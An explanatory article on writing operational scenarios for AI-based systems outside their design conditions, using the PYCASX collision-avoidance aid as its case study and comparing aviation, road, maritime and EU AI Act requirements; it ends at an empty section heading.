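# Operational scenarios outside the design conditions of AI-based systems

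## Operational scenarios, design conditions and fallback

An operational scenario describes, step by step, what a system and each person involved do to carry out a task under stated conditions. Most scenarios describe ordinary use. For systems that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), safety guidance also calls for scenarios outside the conditions the designers planned for, to show what people and equipment fall back on and where the system stops being reliable.

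Suppose an airliner in cruise carries a collision-avoidance aid that gets the positions of other aircraft from radio messages they broadcast about themselves. A smaller aircraft without a transmitter approaches on a converging course. The aid receives no message from it, so the display stays blank and the loudspeaker silent, just as they would in an empty sky. The pilots must spot the other aircraft through the window or hear of it from an air traffic controller, and then choose a manoeuvre on their own. The equipment is working as intended, but the situation is outside its design conditions because the designers assumed that every aircraft nearby would broadcast.

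*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) uses PYCASX as its case study. PYCASX is a research system from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that runs with the flight simulator FlightGear and is meant to give pilots a last resort against a mid-air collision. ACAS X, the family of systems that inspired it, looks up its advice in precomputed tables so large that current certified avionics can hardly store them. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress these tables. The compression loses some information, so the designers propose to pair the networks with small lookup tables that restore the correct advice. PYCASX gets its own aircraft's position from GPS and the positions of other aircraft, called intruders, from ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position, speed and altitude. It uses these data to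 calculate how close the two aircraft will come. One network-based part, VCAS, then proposes vertical manoeuvres and another, HCAS, proposes horizontal ones. If several intruders threaten at once and the proposals do not conflict, the system issues the strongest. The pilot receives the advice through a display and a loudspeaker, and flies the manoeuvre only after judging it safe.

### Where the practice comes from

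Scenarios form part of a larger document, the concept of operations (ConOps), which describes a system from its users' point of view. Engineers wrote such documents before they used machine learning. The international requirements engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, last revised in 2018, covers their contents, and Werner and colleagues build a five-step procedure on it. The writer describes the current system, justifies and describes the change, describes the proposed system, divides the tasks between people and system, and finally writes the operational scenarios. For PYCASX, the current system is ACAS X, and the reason for change is the memory it requires. Under the division of tasks, the system advises the pilot, who decides and acts.

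The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) brought the ConOps into its guidance on machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist a human (level 1) or work in a team with one (level 2). PYCASX seems to belong in level 1, since the pilot both decides and acts. EASA expects the ConOps to list the users with their goals and tasks, explain how users and system share the work, and record the operating conditions and any known risks and limitations.

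EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event in a given environment and aims to fulfil a task. In the cockpit example, the trigger is the approach of the other aircraft, and the difficulty is that information about it never reaches the system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a set of methods from the University of York, distinguishes a scenario from a scene. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot and an office worker in the same corridor. It becomes a scenario once the two approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions and one event leads to another.

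EASA wants scenarios to cover not only nominal cases but also degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues asked more broadly for scenarios in which the system is outside its designed operating conditions, to show its fallback measures and limitations. They cite EASA for this, although the two wordings differ slightly in scope. In the encounter above, the system is of no use even though nothing has degraded. Their published account of PYCASX describes only normal operation, so anyone who wants out-of-design scenarios for it has to write them.

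### Two sets of design conditions

Somebody must write down the design conditions before anyone can say that a situation lies outside them. An AI-based system has two sets of these conditions.

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which developers designed the whole system to work, in line with its ConOps. Werner and colleagues write it as a table of statements that each include or exclude a condition. For example, PYCASX's domain includes intruders that carry ADS-B and excludes adverse weather. In an excluded condition, the crew must not operate the system, or must switch it off.

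Safety arguments depend heavily on this description. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the descriptions of the system and its environment as the basis for many of the assumptions behind system safety. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that a formal domain helps to identify where designers expect correct operation and where they need a fallback, which matters more to a scenario writer. The idea is worth extending from roads to places such as people's homes. Developers usually argue for safety in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins and colleagues divide its top claim into two, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside that context, whether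 a human has taken over as planned or the system has left it by accident.

The constituent design domain applies only to the machine-learned part of the system, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent. This part includes the model and the ordinary software or hardware that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Like the operational domain, the constituent design domain lists parameters, but it must also give the distribution of their values, because developers use it to select and prepare the training data. The distribution also matters because an estimate of how well a model performs on unseen data holds only if those data come from the same distribution as the data used in development. An input can therefore lie within every permitted range and still be of a kind that was rare in the training data.

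EASA names two ways in which data can depart from this domain. An outlier falls outside the range of at least one listed parameter. A novelty satisfies all the listed parameters but would fall outside the domain if the developers had described it correctly, with a parameter they left out. Such an omission can easily happen even at the level of the whole system. In an example from the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, the domain of an office robot lists "doors" but fails to specify their material, and the robot meets a translucent door that its laser scanner cannot detect.

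A constituent design domain can omit parameters of the operational domain and add assumptions that the operational domain does not contain. VCAS, the vertical part of PYCASX, uses only the difference in altitude between two aircraft, so its design domain omits absolute altitude. Werner and colleagues derive the largest difference it must handle from two system-level figures. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the system's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds, so two aircraft can close a vertical gap of at most 10,000 feet in that time. The design domain also adds the assumptions that the pilot reacts in 0 seconds and that GPS has no error.

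Two aircraft at 8,000 feet are outside PYCASX's operational domain, which starts at 10,000 feet, but the difference in their altitudes is still an ordinary input for VCAS. Unless another part of the system checks for the minimum altitude, the networks will presumably produce advice that looks the same as advice given inside the domain.

### One vocabulary for three traditions

Different sectors use the same terms with different meanings. Road vehicle standards use "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions of the whole driving system. EASA uses ODD for the machine-learned part and "operational domain" for the whole system. The York guidance uses "operational domain model". In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins explain that York wanted its own term because they found six definitions of the ODD in work on automated vehicles.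 These include the conditions under which a feature is supposed to function and, far more broadly, everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road. Osborne and Hawkins also match the aerospace ConOps to what road engineers call use cases and operating scenarios.

| Term | Aviation | Road | York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational scenario | Operational scenario, in the ConOps | Use case or operating scenario | Operating scenario |
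| Operational domain | Operational domain (OD) | Operational design domain (ODD) | Operational domain model (ODM) |
| Constituent design domain | AI/ML constituent ODD | – | – |
| Fallback | Fallback measures | Minimum risk manoeuvre, among others | Minimum risk strategy |

The dashes are there for historical reasons. EASA introduced the separate domain for the machine-learned part as a new concept, and York covers machine-learned components in a companion document.

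### Three situations that are easy to confuse

An out-of-design condition is any condition outside the operational domain or outside the constituent design domain. A broken part is a different matter. Werner and colleagues do not sort situations in this way, but PYCASX supplies an example of each:

- **Outside the operational domain:** an intruder without ADS-B crosses the aircraft's path.
- **Inside the operational domain, outside the constituent design domain:** the intruder broadcasts correctly, but the pilot takes five seconds to react.
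- **Inside both, with a failed part:** every listed condition holds, but the cockpit display and loudspeaker have failed and the advice never reaches the crew.

A pilot's five-second delay matters because a system can compensate by issuing its advice earlier only if its designers included the delay in the calculation. If the calculation assumes no delay, a crew that begins a climb of 2,000 feet per minute five seconds late ends up nearly 170 feet below the path that the advice presupposes. A large GPS error, such as a solar storm can cause, belongs in the same category. Read literally, the assumption of 0 seconds puts every human crew outside the constituent design domain on every flight, and the example with the dead loudspeaker could then occur only in a simulator. Werner and colleagues took the figure from earlier research, which is reasonable for a case study, but a developer seeking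 approval would have to replace it.

The three cases call for different remedies. Outside the operational domain, the developers have not promised normal performance, and help will often have to come from elsewhere, here from the crew or the controller. When conditions are outside the constituent design domain but still within the operational domain, users may still expect the system as a whole to work, so the remedy lies in its other parts, such as a check on the inputs or an earlier warning. Conventional safety assessment already deals with failures. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended, which includes malfunction as well as complete loss of function.

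Pilots may not be able to see these differences from the cockpit. The display is blank if the intruder never had a transmitter, if PYCASX's own receiver has failed, or if the sky is empty. A scenario therefore has to name the cause, not just what the pilot sees. A useful test is whose equipment is at fault. A dead transmitter on the intruder is a condition of the environment, whereas a dead receiver on the pilot's own aircraft is a system failure.

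Not every source separates system failures from departures from the operational domain. Osborne and Hawkins count the state of the system itself, so a failed part can take a system out of its domain. One of their analyses combines a light level of 11 lux or less with a lighting failure and a broken infrared camera, which together leave the machine effectively blind. Either convention is acceptable, provided the author of the scenario states which one applies.

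### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

A fallback is the planned response when people can no longer rely on the AI function. It may be a handover (the transfer of a task from the system to a person or back), a reduced mode or a stop. Osborne and Hawkins base the choice on how urgent the danger is. If leaving the operational domain makes operation unsafe at once, the system may need to hand over to a human or perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. Otherwise, it can continue under restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed, within what they call a reduced operational domain model.

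The minimal risk condition is the stable state that a fallback is meant to reach. For a car, this typically means being stopped, and the manoeuvre is how the car gets there. Osborne and Hawkins ask more generally for the state with the lowest risk of harm, which for a mobile robot might mean moving to the least obstructed spot nearby.

This scheme fits aviation less well. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and PYCASX does not fly the aircraft, so it has no controls to hand over. Instead, the crew takes over the task of noticing the conflict. In a sensible minimal risk condition, the pilots would know that the aid is unavailable and use other means to keep their distance from other traffic.

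Boundary recognition is the detection, by the system or its operator, that an out-of-design condition has begun, is near or has ended. In the opening example, this does not happen in time. Without it, even an excellent fallback never starts. Detecting the end of the condition needs as much care as detecting its beginning. Osborne and Hawkins describe fast-moving clouds that push the light level back and forth across the 11-lux threshold, so that a machine with a single threshold would switch continually between normal and reduced operation. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a deliberate gap between two thresholds. For example, the machine might slow down at 11 lux and speed up again only at 15.

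## Why an assessment must go outside the design conditions, and which rules require it

Developers could define the operational domain, demonstrate safety inside it and forbid use everywhere else. They might prefer this to writing scenarios for conditions in which nobody should be using their system, because it is simpler. Whether it is enough depends on which conditions the evidence for a learned model covers, and on how much of the time the system operates outside them.

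### From the training data to the safety case

A learned model's measured performance holds only for data like those used in its development. This limit applies even in PYCASX, where small lookup tables beside the neural networks keep the advice correct, as Werner and colleagues explain. "Correct" here means only that the advice matches the original ACAS X tables, so the guarantee does not cover situations outside those tables, for which there is no original advice to compare with.

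The networks still produce outputs outside their design domain. Programmers have to decide what should happen beyond the last row of a lookup table, but a neural network has no such endpoint. If VCAS receives an altitude difference of 12,000 feet, although its design domain stops at 10,000, the network will calculate a proposal just as it would for 2,000 feet, unless another component rejects the input first. The proposal may be good, but nobody has grounds for relying on it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, a conceptual paper on safety engineering, observe that neural networks are usually not robust on unseen inputs. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What’s Really Different with AI?*, trace the problem to the networks' nonlinear structure, which lets them approximate almost any relation between input and output but also means that a slight change in the input can alter the output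 sharply.

An input can also be outside the design conditions without being extreme. Hawkins and colleagues describe software that detects tumours in radiological images only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because the developers had training data only for those ages. A 55-year-old patient is outside both ranges, but the scan probably looks like any other to the staff who load it.

A person may still catch a bad output if they are present and have a reason to look. Rueß and Burton write that the assumptions of traditional safety engineering include deterministic behaviour, well-defined operating contexts and fallback to a responsible human operator. The last assumption fails for automatic emergency braking, which has to act faster than any driver could.

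The human role shrinks as the levels in EASA's 2024 concept paper rise. At level 2B the user can still intervene in every action of the system. At level 3A the user has limited authority and acts on an alert, and at level 3B no user takes part. If a level 3A system does not detect that it has left its domain, it raises no alert, and its user is in practice no more involved than at level 3B, just when the system most needs supervision. In PYCASX the pilot makes every decision, but a blank display gives the pilot no reason to look for an intruder.

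This limits what developers can claim in a safety case that stays inside the domain. Rueß and Burton express the safety claim for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of situations that the developers know and have classed as safe, and EB(S) is the set of situations that emergency braking from S leads to. The formula means that braking from any situation in S leaves the car in a situation in S. Even a complete proof of this would not cover a car that starts outside S, for example on a road surface that the developers never considered.

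How much the omission matters is a question of arithmetic. Let p be the share of operating time that a system spends outside its domain, R_in the rate of dangerous events inside and R_out the rate outside. The overall rate is then

R = (1 − p) × R_in + p × R_out

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system spends 2 percent of its time outside its design conditions, and that dangerous events occur at a rate of 100 per million hours there and 1 per million hours otherwise. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100, or 2.98 per million hours. Operation outside the design conditions contributes 2.00 of that, about two-thirds of all dangerous events. A safety case limited to the design conditions, however convincing, would cover only the remaining third.

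For some systems, p is small enough, or R_out moderate enough, that the second term hardly matters. One example may be a tool that sorts maintenance photographs when a mechanic inspects every part anyway. But a developer who wants to neglect the second term has to give a reason why it is small, and finding that reason requires looking outside the domain.

### How the York guidance divides the claim

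In the York guidance, R. Hawkins and colleagues start the safety case from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its "entire operational life", which includes any time it spends outside the domain. They therefore split the claim into an inside claim and an outside claim. The inside claim rests on finding the hazardous scenarios inside the domain and reducing their risk.

To support the outside claim, a developer has to argue that the system detects when it is leaving its domain, that it then follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe, and that it remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. The guidance covers systems that make decisions without direct human control, whereas PYCASX only advises, but the claims still apply if the crew counts as part of the system. Either the equipment or the pilots must detect that the advice has become unreliable,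 the pilots must have another way to keep clear of traffic, and switching between the two must not create a new danger, as it might if the advice stopped halfway through a climb.

This part of the method is not new. The guidance was first issued in July 2022, and version 1.1 of July 2026 mainly revises the verification stage, with minor changes elsewhere. The revised stage is a slightly poor fit for the outside claim, because it requires developers to show that their test cases are sufficient within the defined operating context. The guidance refers developers to the same stage for the strategy outside the domain, so they must work out for themselves what sufficient testing means where no defined context exists.

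York's method also does not define what counts as "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition exists, but acknowledge that risk perception, trade-offs between new risks and benefits, and ethical questions all complicate it. For operation outside the domain, they also require a record of the risks that each group of stakeholders is prepared to accept, which can help. The people who bear a risk often do not decide whether it is acceptable. With an autonomous car, the engineers make that decision, while the occupants and other road users bear the risk. With PYCASX, some of the people at risk are in the aircraft without a transmitter and have probably never heard of the system.

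### Where the scenarios belong

Two teams could accept this argument and still produce very different documents, because sources differ on when to consider conditions outside the operational domain. Under the York guidance, the operating scenarios that developers define and validate in the first stage all lie within the domain. Developers consider conditions outside it only in the seventh of eight stages, when they describe the key features of the environment beyond the boundary, work out which scenarios could follow from an excursion and analyse which of these are hazardous. The stages feed back into one another, so developers can still change the domain after a discovery in the seventh, but by then a design will usually exist. Werner and colleagues put scenarios from both inside and outside the domain into the ConOps, the first document a team writes.

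The choice affects who learns about the system's limits. York's seventh stage produces analysis reports for safety engineers, developers and assessors. A team that followed the guidance exactly could publish a carefully validated set of operating scenarios in which the system never leaves its domain. A pilot who read them would not learn about the blank display. Werner and colleagues want every stakeholder to understand the scenarios, whatever their technical background, because they regard this understanding as the foundation of trust in the system. However, they state that their framework is not sufficient for a complete assurance case, and describing a fallback in a ConOps does not prove that it works.

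It is sensible to write the scenario once, in the ConOps, and cite it in the safety case next to the evidence. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, argues similarly that for automated road vehicles, operation outside the ODDs can leave critical gaps in the safety argument, which a ConOps could fill.

### Objections

Hawkins and colleagues accept that the conditions outside a domain have no limit. They do not expect an exhaustive description, because developers can analyse only what they can imagine. Generalisations and approximations are acceptable to them. They say much the same about conditions inside the domain, since an urban street has too many scenarios for anyone to specify them all. Incompleteness is therefore not a reason to leave out the conditions outside the domain, because it would rule out the ordinary safety case as well.

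A fallback also requires less knowledge than this objection implies. Once the PYCASX crew know that the aid is unreliable, they look out of the window and talk to the controller, whether the cause is a solar storm, bad weather or a condition nobody has thought of. One well-tested fallback can therefore cover many causes, provided that someone notices the problem and the cause does not disable the fallback too. Thick cloud, for example, blocks the view from the window.

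A gap remains because a condition that nobody imagined gets no scenario. Nolte and colleagues treat this as a residual risk that developers can reduce but never fully remove, and conclude that developers must monitor the system in the field. If developers find evidence that an assumption made in development does not hold, and that they have therefore underestimated the risk, they should reassess and update the system. In severe cases they should be able to ground the whole fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

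A ban on use outside the design conditions works well when people can choose and check those conditions beforehand. PYCASX already has such a ban for its excluded conditions, and it looks easier than an assessment. Pilots can follow it for altitude, because they know their own and can leave the aid off below 10,000 feet. But they cannot check whether every aircraft that might cross their path in the next minute carries ADS-B, because they have no data on aircraft without it.

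Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which a system can end up operating outside its domain, and none requires anyone to break a rule. They give the examples of a road vehicle caught in a flash flood and a drone that severe weather blows out to sea, where it loses contact with its base station. A ban on operating outside the domain also does not settle what happens when people comply with it. If a crew switches off PYCASX because the weather has deteriorated, the pilots must take over its share of the lookout, in conditions that may make looking out harder. York's outside claim covers this case too.

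Hazard analysis already uses the methods needed here, so safety engineers could argue that they do all this already. For the analysis outside the domain, Hawkins and colleagues suggest established techniques such as Hazop, in which a team goes through a design and asks what would follow from each possible deviation. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed.

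The difficulty lies in what engineers use as input to these methods. Rueß and Burton explain that earlier safety work on electronic systems mainly traced the effects of malfunctions caused by random hardware failures or design faults. An analysis of PYCASX that took this approach would include a dead receiver. It might well omit an intruder that never had a transmitter, because none of the aircraft's own equipment has malfunctioned. It would almost certainly omit the pilot's five-second delay, which is dangerous only because of an assumption in the VCAS design domain. The people who analyse the whole aircraft may never have seen that document.

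Nolte and colleagues argue that standards and research draw too sharp a line between problems that come from AI and those that do not. Much of the uncertainty comes from the open world in which a system operates, and any system that works there needs a careful definition of the inputs it may meet, whether or not it contains a learned model. The questions specific to AI are whether the training data cover those inputs and how a model's measured performance translates into the safety of the system. ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle specification for AI safety, presupposes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the system, and gives no method for connecting that analysis to the analysis of the model. Ordinary hazard analysis can therefore cover out-of-design conditions if someone tells the analysts what the model assumes and tells the model's developers what the operating conditions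 are, for example through a scenario that states both.

### What European aviation asks for

For applicants to EASA, the closest thing to a requirement is objective CO-04 of the 2024 concept paper. It states that the applicant "should define and document the ConOps", with a focus on the operational domain and on "specific operational limitations and assumptions". The objective does not mention scenarios, but the means of compliance that EASA anticipates for it call for scenarios centred on the end user "with sufficient coverage of the high-level tasks". The request to consider degraded modes appears below that, in a note.

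Because of this layering, an applicant could write one fair-weather scenario for each task, meet the wording of the objective and of the means of compliance, and depart only from a note. Werner and colleagues demand out-of-design scenarios, which is stricter than anything in that passage. An assessor who wants such scenarios has a better basis in the objective's mention of limitations and assumptions. One such assumption is that every intruder broadcasts its position, and a scenario is a natural way to show what happens when one does not. Objective CO-05 can also help. Under it, the applicant should document how the development takes account of end users' input, and the anticipated means of compliance would involve their representatives from planning to approval. Pilots are likely to raise the question of traffic without transmitters unprompted.

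None of this is binding yet. The concept paper uses "should" throughout and describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. It can still affect certification projects, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out the agency's position on a particular issue in a single project. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA was working on several such projects and might certify an AI-based air traffic detection system in early 2026.

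EASA is preparing formal rules and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The agency uses a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) to put draft rules out for comment. In its summary, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, so an aid like PYCASX would fall within its scope.

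The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each field of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as the year for this proposal, but it had not appeared by September either. Until both proposals become law, a developer can use NPA 2025-07 as a sign of where the rules are heading but cannot claim compliance with it.

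In June 2026 EASA released a new version of the concept paper for consultation, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems. According to the agency, these applications make possible operations in which the user may be "remotely present, or not present during the operation". Handing the task to a pilot will not be an adequate fallback for such systems. The objectives may change with the scope, so anyone who cites CO-04 should also name the issue of the paper. The wording here comes from Issue 02.

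EASA's general description of its approach still emphasises operation inside the domain. In a 2026 discussion paper for directors general of civil aviation, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Taken alone, this corresponds only to York's claim about operation inside the domain. EASA adds that its themes, of which assurance is only one, are most useful in combination. An applicant would be unwise to read the description as permission to leave conditions outside the domain unassessed.

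### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses the term "intended purpose" rather than "operational domain". It defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use that the provider has specified, so operation outside those conditions falls outside the intended purpose. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as in intended use.

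The Act's definition of misuse covers only some out-of-design conditions. It refers to use that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A crew that leaves PYCASX on below 10,000 feet fits this definition well, but a solar storm that corrupts the GPS position fits poorly because nobody has misused the system.

Article 15 partly closes the gap. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that may occur within the system or its environment. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this, but the Act does not require them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must be comprehensible to deployers, meaning the organisations or persons that use the system, and must set out the known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. The instructions for a hospital using the tumour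 software would therefore include the age gap between 45 and 65. Article 13 does not require a step-by-step account of what happens when such a patient arrives, though that may be the clearest way to explain the risk.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU sector legislation. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

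The Act applies these articles to aircraft equipment indirectly, by requiring the EU's legislators to take them into account when they write aviation rules. The purpose of NPA 2025-07 is to do this. The developers of PYCASX would therefore meet Articles 9, 13 and 15 in the form that EASA gives them.

It is not always clear which systems the Act covers. Nolte and colleagues call its definition of an AI system extremely broad, because any sufficiently complex set of rules could count as inferring outputs from inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 uses a narrower definition that excludes systems that follow only predefined rules. The neural networks in PYCASX meet both definitions. It is debatable whether the precomputed tables of ACAS X do, but if either system relied on ADS-B alone, it would miss an intruder without a transmitter.

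### Road vehicles and ships

Regulators of automated driving already require more than a ban on use outside the design conditions. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without continuous input from the driver. Before an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must prompt the driver to take over, early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does not respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a sudden change in the weather, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the event. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself.

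Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 extends this approach to fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to take over. The system must recognise the boundaries of its ODD and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it can no longer continue. Both texts bind manufacturers who seek approval under them. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, so a developer should check which text now applies to a given vehicle.

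The road rules are stricter than the aviation guidance about behaviour, but they require less explanation. They specify what the vehicle must do at the boundary of its design conditions, and the manufacturer must convince an approval authority that the vehicle does it. The rules do not require an explanation of the event that a passenger, fleet manager or police officer could understand.

The approach of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) is closer to that of Werner and colleagues. Its code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, combines a ConOps with an "operational envelope", the maritime counterpart of the operational domain. It also provides for fallback states that a ship can enter when it cannot stay within the envelope. The IMO planned to adopt the code as a voluntary instrument in May 2026, collect experience with it and bring a mandatory version into force on 1 January 2032.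 One case such a code must deal with, described in the York guidance, is a ship that can navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. On a waterway of varying width, the ship may have to hand control to the crew and take it back several times in one voyage, so crossing the boundary becomes part of routine operation.

### The requirements compared

The table leaves out NPA 2025-07, because EASA may still change its wording in response to the comments.

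| Text | Must out-of-design conditions be described? | Must fallback be shown? | Who must be able to read it? | Binding in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, objective CO-04 and its notes | Limitations and assumptions, yes; scenarios for degraded modes only in a note | Not in this objective | Centred on end users | No, but EASA can refer to it in individual projects |
| Werner and colleagues | Yes, as scenarios in the ConOps | Yes | Every stakeholder, whatever their background | No, research proposal |
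| Hawkins and colleagues | Yes, in a separate stage | Yes, with evidence that it works | Mainly safety engineers, developers and assessors | No, voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Foreseeable misuse and circumstances that may lead to risk | Not necessarily; backup plans are one option | Deployers | Not yet; from December 2027 or August 2028, and through EASA's rules in aviation |
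| UN Regulation No. 157 | The events that end automated operation | Yes, takeover request and minimum risk manoeuvre | Approval authority | Yes, for approvals under it |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | The boundaries of the ODD | Yes, minimal risk condition | Approval authority | Yes, for EU approval of fully automated vehicles |
| IMO MASS Code | The limits of the operational envelope | Yes, fallback states | Chiefly the ship's flag state and its operators | No; mandatory version planned for 2032 |

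## Finding the out-of-design conditions that need a scenario

A team that accepts these requirements still has to choose from an unlimited number of conditions. The search can start from something finite, the table in which the developers set out the operational domain. Werner and colleagues explain how to build such a table, and Hawkins and colleagues how to analyse operation beyond it. With a few additions, their methods combine into nine steps:

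1. Take the table of the operational domain.
2. Negate each row.
3. Add conditions that the table does not list.
4. Compare the operational domain with the constituent design domain.
5. Go through the ways in which the system could end up outside its domain.
6. Describe the environment outside.
7. Analyse the hazards with HAZOP or STPA.
8. Check the results against field data.
9. Rank the conditions and select.

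Later steps often turn up conditions that belong in the table, so a team should expect to go through the list more than once.

### Negating the rows

PYCASX's table has 37 rows. Each names an attribute, such as the intruder's altitude, gives a value or a range, and either includes it in the domain or excludes it. To negate a row, the writer imagines a flight in which it no longer holds. A value can fall below or above its range, so the altitude band from 10,000 to 66,000 feet yields one flight at 9,000 feet and another at 67,000. For a category, the writer substitutes a different one, for example by making the intruder a helicopter instead of an aeroplane. For an excluded condition, such as adverse weather, the writer imagines a flight in which it occurs.

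Eight rows have no negation because they already cover every possible value. They are the latitude and longitude of the airspace, and the latitude, longitude and heading of each of the two aircraft. The remaining rows give at most 29 single departures, one for each. The number of distinct conditions is lower, because altitude has three rows and ADS-B has two. The row for flight rules includes both instrument and visual flight, so hardly anything falls outside it.

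A negated row is more useful with a number attached. The limit on traffic density, 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, means little to most readers until it is converted to a number of aircraft. PYCASX must receive broadcasts from at least 20 nautical miles away, and a circle of that radius covers about 1,257 square nautical miles, so the limit corresponds to about 75 aircraft within reception range. The 20-mile range also fits the design's maximum speed and look-ahead time. Two aircraft flying head-on at the maximum of 600 knots each close at 1,200 knots and cover 20 nautical miles in 60 seconds, which is how far ahead the system looks. If the reception range drops to 10 miles, an intruder at these speeds appears only 30 seconds before the aircraft meet.

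The conditions in some rows may not hold even in routine flight. One is that the pilot's own aircraft must be able to climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute. Climb performance falls with altitude, so a heavy airliner near its ceiling may be unable to climb that fast even when nothing on board has failed. Two other rows exclude terrain and structures, because Werner and colleagues assume that the airspace contains none and leave such conflicts to other equipment, like the ground proximity warning system. But Alpine peaks rise well above 10,000 feet, so an analyst should ask what happens if PYCASX advises a descent near them.

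Vague rows in the table are hard to negate. One excludes "adverse conditions" without giving a threshold, so nobody can say exactly when a flight has entered them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agricultural robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and then encounters sleet. The writer can ask the developers for a measurable limit or, if they have none, write the scenario about the doubtful case.

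The writer also has to decide how finely to divide a row. According to Hawkins and colleagues, coarse elements hide differences that matter for safety, while very fine ones produce too many combinations to analyse. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would divide "people" into children and adults. A practical test is whether the response would differ. The PYCASX crew must keep the same lookout for gliders and light aircraft without transmitters, so one condition can cover both. A helicopter that broadcasts its position needs its own condition because it can stop in mid-air.

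### Conditions the table does not list

Werner and colleagues assume that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they require developers to validate that assumption later.

A team can find omissions by comparing PYCASX's table with a list of parameter types. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes environmental parameters, operational parameters such as speed limits, and system health parameters, which cover wear, failed sensors and damaged components. PYCASX's table has no rows for system health, so a team that counts broken parts as out-of-design conditions has to add them.

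The ConOps description is another source of out-of-design conditions. PYCASX's design includes a function that resolves conflicting proposals when several intruders threaten, but Werner and colleagues do not describe what the pilot then hears. They also assume that the two aircraft do not coordinate, so an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system might begin a manoeuvre at the same moment and in the same direction as the aircraft using PYCASX.

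Deliberate interference belongs on the list too. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) cites a simulator study of attacks on TCAS, the older system that ACAS X is meant to replace. Crews who believed TCAS was malfunctioning tended to restrict it to alerts without instructions or put it on standby. An attacker who creates false traffic may therefore lead a crew to limit or stop using working equipment.

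Some errors leave every value within its range. Kaakai and colleagues call such data inliers and give wrong units as a cause. For example, if a cruising altitude of 11,000 metres (about 36,000 feet) enters the system as 11,000 feet, the number is still within PYCASX's altitude band. A range check therefore accepts it, and the system places the intruder about 25,000 feet too low.

The table format also causes omissions. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot express conditions that depend on one another, because each row gives only the full range of one parameter. For example, a motionless aeroplane at 66,000 feet satisfies PYCASX's rows for altitude and speed, since the permitted speed starts at 0 knots. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can drive in fog only by day, below 60 miles per hour and with at least 10 metres of visibility. A writer who negated three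 separate rows could miss that these limits apply together.

The format also has no place for durations. Losing GPS for one second violates the condition in the same row as losing it for a minute, although a crew might never notice the shorter loss. Until someone extends the format, the writer can add if–then statements and durations in plain sentences below the table.

### Comparing the two domains

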